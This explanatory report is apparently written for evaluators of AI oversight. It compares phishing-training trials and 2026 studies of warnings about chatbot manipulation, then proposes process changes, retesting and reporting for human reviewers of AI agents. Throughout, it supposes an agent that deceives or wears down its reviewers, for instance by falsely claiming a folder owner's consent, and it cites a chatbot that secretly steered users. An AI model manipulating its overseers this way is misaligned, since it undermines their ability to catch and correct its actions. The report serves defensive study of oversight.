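In the other trial, training seemed to make employees more likely to fall for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, and the company sent each of them eight test emails in that time. Half the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page whenever they fell for one. That half took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, while the other half did so 2,155 times.

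One possible reason is a false sense of security. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the employees who remembered the training page said seeing it had made them feel safe. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence. The training was also voluntary, so the trial doesn't show what compulsory training would have done.

### The case for training

In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Roger Grimes of the training company KnowBe4 acknowledges his bias and replies to the hospital study. He argues that such studies are limited and don't run training as his company recommends, with tests at least once a month. He reports that click rates among KnowBe4's customers fall from more than 30% to under 5%. KnowBe4's *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* claims that weekly tests reduce risk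 2.74 times as effectively as tests held less than once a quarter.

These figures come from far more people than either trial, but Grimes doesn't compare them with an untrained control group. In the hospital trial, the click rate could change by almost 30 points depending on the email, so a fall from 30% to 5% might partly reflect emails that were easier to spot. Staff may also learn to recognise the company's tests. The hospital sent tests roughly every month, so infrequent testing can't easily explain its result.

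Grimes argues more convincingly that technical controls always let something through. The hospital's own security chief, Scott Currie, relies on both technology and training. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), the hospital receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them, and even a 99.9% success rate could let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious ones that people would have to deal with.

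Different training might also work better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier field experiment with 355 university students and staff, in which mindfulness-based training reduced susceptibility more than rule-based training did. But Ho and colleagues describe a later study by Lain's group in which training helped a little, though no more than an email warning of consequences for failing future tests, so the reminder may have been the useful part of the training.

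People who oversee AI may take training more seriously than hospital staff did, because reviewing is part of their job. All of them should get the training, not only those who missed a planted item. It is most likely to help when reviewers lack specific knowledge. For example, a reviewer needs to be told that the green mark doesn't cover folder permissions if she doesn't know, but another course probably won't help much if she knows this and is tired after reviewing 60 changes.

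### Warnings during the conversation

A warning at the moment of decision doesn't depend on what the reviewer remembers from a course. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, a short warning above the test emails cut dangerous actions by about two-thirds, from 2,994 to 998. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did not do significantly better. But the company put these warnings only on its test emails, so staff could learn that a warning always meant a fake. Warnings from a monitor that also flags harmless changes would probably have less effect.

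Two experiments from 2026 tested warnings about manipulation by an AI system. They measured *recognition* (noticing the manipulation) and *resistance* (not being swayed by it).

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot. At ten points the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or by describing one hotel much more warmly than another. A separate program watched the conversation and appeared on screen as a cartoon dog. The researchers compared four versions of it with no intervention:

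| Version | How often people followed the steered advice |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no intervention. With 30 people in each group, the results don't establish that it works better than a briefing or a compulsory reply. But they give operators a reason to test a simple warning before building one that delays every decision.

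The dismissable warning increased resistance without any measurable increase in recognition. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten, and no version of the tool changed this significantly. People who had just seen the warning may have thought they didn't need to flag the message as well, but they didn't report more manipulation afterwards either.

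The warnings may also have made people more likely to refuse advice in general. The table gives percentages only for the steered advice, so readers can't tell from it whether people also turned down more good advice. The program also often warned at the wrong time, since its output didn't match the researchers' script for about 20% of the chatbot's messages.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed tool, DISARM, on 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. DISARM interrupted once, after the third reply, to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative, and then labelled manipulative messages. Users could open an explanation of the tactic and its possible purpose.

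People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. With DISARM, they also thought the advice was more biased and trusted the chatbot less, but their intention to act on the advice fell by less than their trust in the chatbot's motives. Even with the labels on screen, 40.5% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% confronted the chatbot about its motives.

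The 78% is close to a best case, because DISARM didn't have to detect tactics. It read the one the chatbot had chosen before writing each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried a language model that judged only the text, it hardly agreed with human raters, who agreed only moderately with each other. An AI system that works against its overseers can't be relied on to label its own tactics. Evaluators can still test perfect warnings, because their red team knows which messages are manipulative. If those warnings don't reduce wrongful approvals in an exercise, there is no point in building an imperfect detector.

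Evaluators should score whether reviewers recognise manipulation separately from whether they resist it. A reviewer may refuse a bad change without recognising the manipulation, in which case she won't know to report it. If she recognises it but approves the change anyway, the process needs to require more than her approval.

### Changing what one approval can do

Operators can change the process in at least five ways.

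| Change | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation through a second channel | The reviewer believes something false that the agent told her | A few minutes of another person's time |
| Approval by two people with separate evidence | One reviewer is tired, misled or under pressure | Twice the skilled reading, and longer waits |
| A delay before irreversible actions | Someone discovers a mistake too late to undo it | Slower work, including urgent fixes |
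| Narrow permissions | A wrong approval opens more than the task needs | More requests for exceptions |
| Easy reporting | Someone notices a problem and tells nobody who can act | Time to sort through the reports |

When a company's own AI agent makes a request, the reviewer has to confirm the facts in it rather than the sender's identity. If the agent claims that a folder's owner agreed to open it, the reviewer should ask the owner in a channel that the agent can't write to. This check should be compulsory, because people may skip an optional one. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people could follow links to both hotels' ratings, yet half of those who weren't warned chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel.

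A second approver adds little if she reads the same summary from the agent and can see that her colleague has already approved. One approver could read the code while the other reads a list of who would gain access to what, taken directly from the system. Neither should see the other's decision until both have recorded their own. The case for this is mainly a calculation: if the approvers' errors are independent, the chance that both miss an item is the product of their individual miss rates. A combined exercise should therefore measure how often both miss the same item.

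A delay helps only if someone might discover the problem before the delay ends. Lain and colleagues found that about 10% of the reports of a test email arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40% within half an hour. An hour's delay would therefore be useful for a change that many people can see. If only one reviewer sees the change, somebody has to be assigned to look again. In July 2026, AISI's monitoring took three days to raise an alarm, so an hour's delay would not have helped.

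**Narrow permissions.** If the coding agent's account can't alter folder permissions, it doesn't matter how persuasive the agent is about them. Ho and colleagues similarly think organisations may get better value against phishing from technical measures such as hardware security keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. Both can protect people who have been fooled. AISI made this kind of repair when it tightened internet controls after its incident. But narrow permissions can backfire if they send reviewers too many prompts. Blocking an action outright is better than adding a prompt that people nearly always approve.

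There is good field evidence for making reporting easy. In the study by Lain and colleagues, a company added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and staff used it at a steady rate for 15 months. About 68% of their reports were correct, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. Software sorted the reports first, which left the IT department with about 1.5 a day from more than 21,000 people. Employees who were told they had been right reported more afterwards. In the last five months, the reports revealed 252 real phishing campaigns.

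The button worked because many people received similar emails. Employees reported only about 9% of the test emails. That is enough when 100 people get the same email, but not when only one reviewer sees a request. Overseers may report more often, since it is part of their job. Their reports should reach the other reviewers quickly, in case the agent resubmits a refused change.

A rough calculation shows why process changes often deserve priority over training. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 20% of planted changes. If training lowered the odds of a mistake by 9.5%, as it did in the hospital trial, the rate would fall to about 18%. A second approver who also misses 20%, independently of the first, would reduce it to 4%. Even if she missed 60% of the faults that the first approver missed, the rate would still fall to 12%. The hospital figure may not apply to code review, and a second approver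 costs much more than a course. But training would have to be several times as effective as it was at the hospital to bring the rate down to even 12%.

### Retesting with new items

Reviewers who see the same planted changes again after a repair may catch them because they remember them or talked about them in the debriefing. A retest therefore needs new items that test the same weakness in a different form, such as a shared calendar instead of a folder. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long phishing study with more than 13,000 test emails in which nobody received the same template twice.

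New items, however, may be easier or harder than the old ones. Ho and colleagues found that a fake message about open enrolment for benefits fooled 7.6% of staff and one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%, although both concerned benefits. Difficulty ratings help, but rotating the items is safer. The evaluators can prepare 40 faults before the first round and divide them at random into two sets. Half the reviewers see set A before the repair and set B after it, and the other half see set B first. If one set is harder, it affects both rounds equally. Reviewers who have finished a set mustn't discuss it with those who haven't, so the evaluators have to either delay the full debriefing until after the second round or prepare a third set.

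Rotation doesn't account for other changes between the rounds, such as a better model or a quieter month. If the operators can introduce the repair for half the team first, the other half shows what would have happened without it.

The retest also needs enough decisions to show whether the repair worked. If reviewers wrongly approve 12 of 60 planted changes (20%) before the repair and 6 of 60 (10%) after it, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so the repair may have done nothing. The evaluators would need about 200 independent decisions in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size. A small team can't easily provide that many, but it can more easily check whether a process change works as designed, for example by trying to carry out a planted change with one approval when the new process requires two.

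Evaluators can rerun old test items on a repaired monitor to check whether the repair fixed the known fault, unless the developers have tuned the monitor on those items. New items show whether the repair fixed anything more. The evaluators should then test the monitor and the reviewers together again, because repairing one safeguard can change how well the other works. If a repair adds a second approver, the first may read less carefully because she knows that someone else will check.

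The red team should know about the repair if a deployed agent could find out about it. Otherwise the retest shows only that the old attack no longer works. Earlier research cited by Ho and colleagues found that the benefits of security training disappeared within one to five months. A retest a week after a course could look good only because the training is recent, so evaluators should run another about six months later.

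### Reporting without blame or instructions for attackers

A useful report lets someone who wasn't there decide what to fix. For each weakness, it should state the role and the kind of request, the number of wrongful approvals and of decisions, the prevalence of planted items, and what else was on the reviewer's screen. It should also name the person responsible for the repair, and give the result of the retest. An entry based on invented results might read:

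> Reviewers approved 24 of 100 planted changes to access rights when the agent asked repeatedly and the screen showed only a green mark for a passed check. Planted items made up 5% of their work. The screen now lists what the check does not cover. In a retest with new items, reviewers approved 9 of 100.

The entry doesn't assign blame, but leaving out names isn't always enough to keep people anonymous. If the evaluators report that one of the two reviewers on the night shift approved a change, her colleagues will soon work out who it was. The evaluators should combine small groups until no figure can be traced to one person, even if this hides a difference between shifts. They can still tell the shift manager that night staffing needs attention, without giving the count. In both phishing trials, the outside researchers received only anonymised data. The hospital also assured its staff that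 their results would not affect their employment.

The people making the repair need more detail than the public and may have to see the exact change, the log and the agent's messages. A public version can give the category of attack, the failure rate and the repair, but leave out the wording that worked, the list of things the monitor doesn't check, and the number of requests it takes to wear reviewers down. Ho and colleagues show that this can still be informative. Their contract with the company that supplied the test emails barred them from printing the emails, so they published a brief description and a failure rate for each one. Readers can see how much the emails differed without getting a set of templates.

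Publication should normally wait until the repair has passed its retest. Software companies can often fix a reported fault within a few months, but a human weakness such as trust in a reliable agent may never go away completely. In that case, the evaluators can publish the finding once a process change limits the damage. They should keep the planted items private for longer, because future reviewers could read them and developers might train models on them. If a weakness puts another organisation at risk, that organisation needs to hear about it before the public does.

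### What rules and company policies require

Current rules and policies treat manipulation mainly as a danger to users and the public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Someone who approves an AI system's changes to a power grid could arguably count as such a decision-maker, but the code doesn't specifically require signatories to test the people who oversee AI systems.

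Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a capability level for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company's studies with 10,101 members of the public are relevant to this kind of misuse. The framework deals separately with models that might undermine their operators' control, and for these it emphasises the model's own abilities and automated monitoring.

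OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left the problem to its usage policies and misuse investigations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, has no separate threshold for manipulation. It covers sabotage by AI models, which could involve deceiving an overseer, but covering sabotage doesn't oblige the company to measure how often models deceive overseers.

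In these versions, none of the four documents specifically requires testing overseers, as distinct from users. Companies revise their frameworks often, so evaluators should check the current text before citing one as a reason for or against an exercise.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer, although they don't apply yet. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and developers must design the systems so that those people can stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But the Act doesn't specifically require anyone to measure how often both people confirm a false match.
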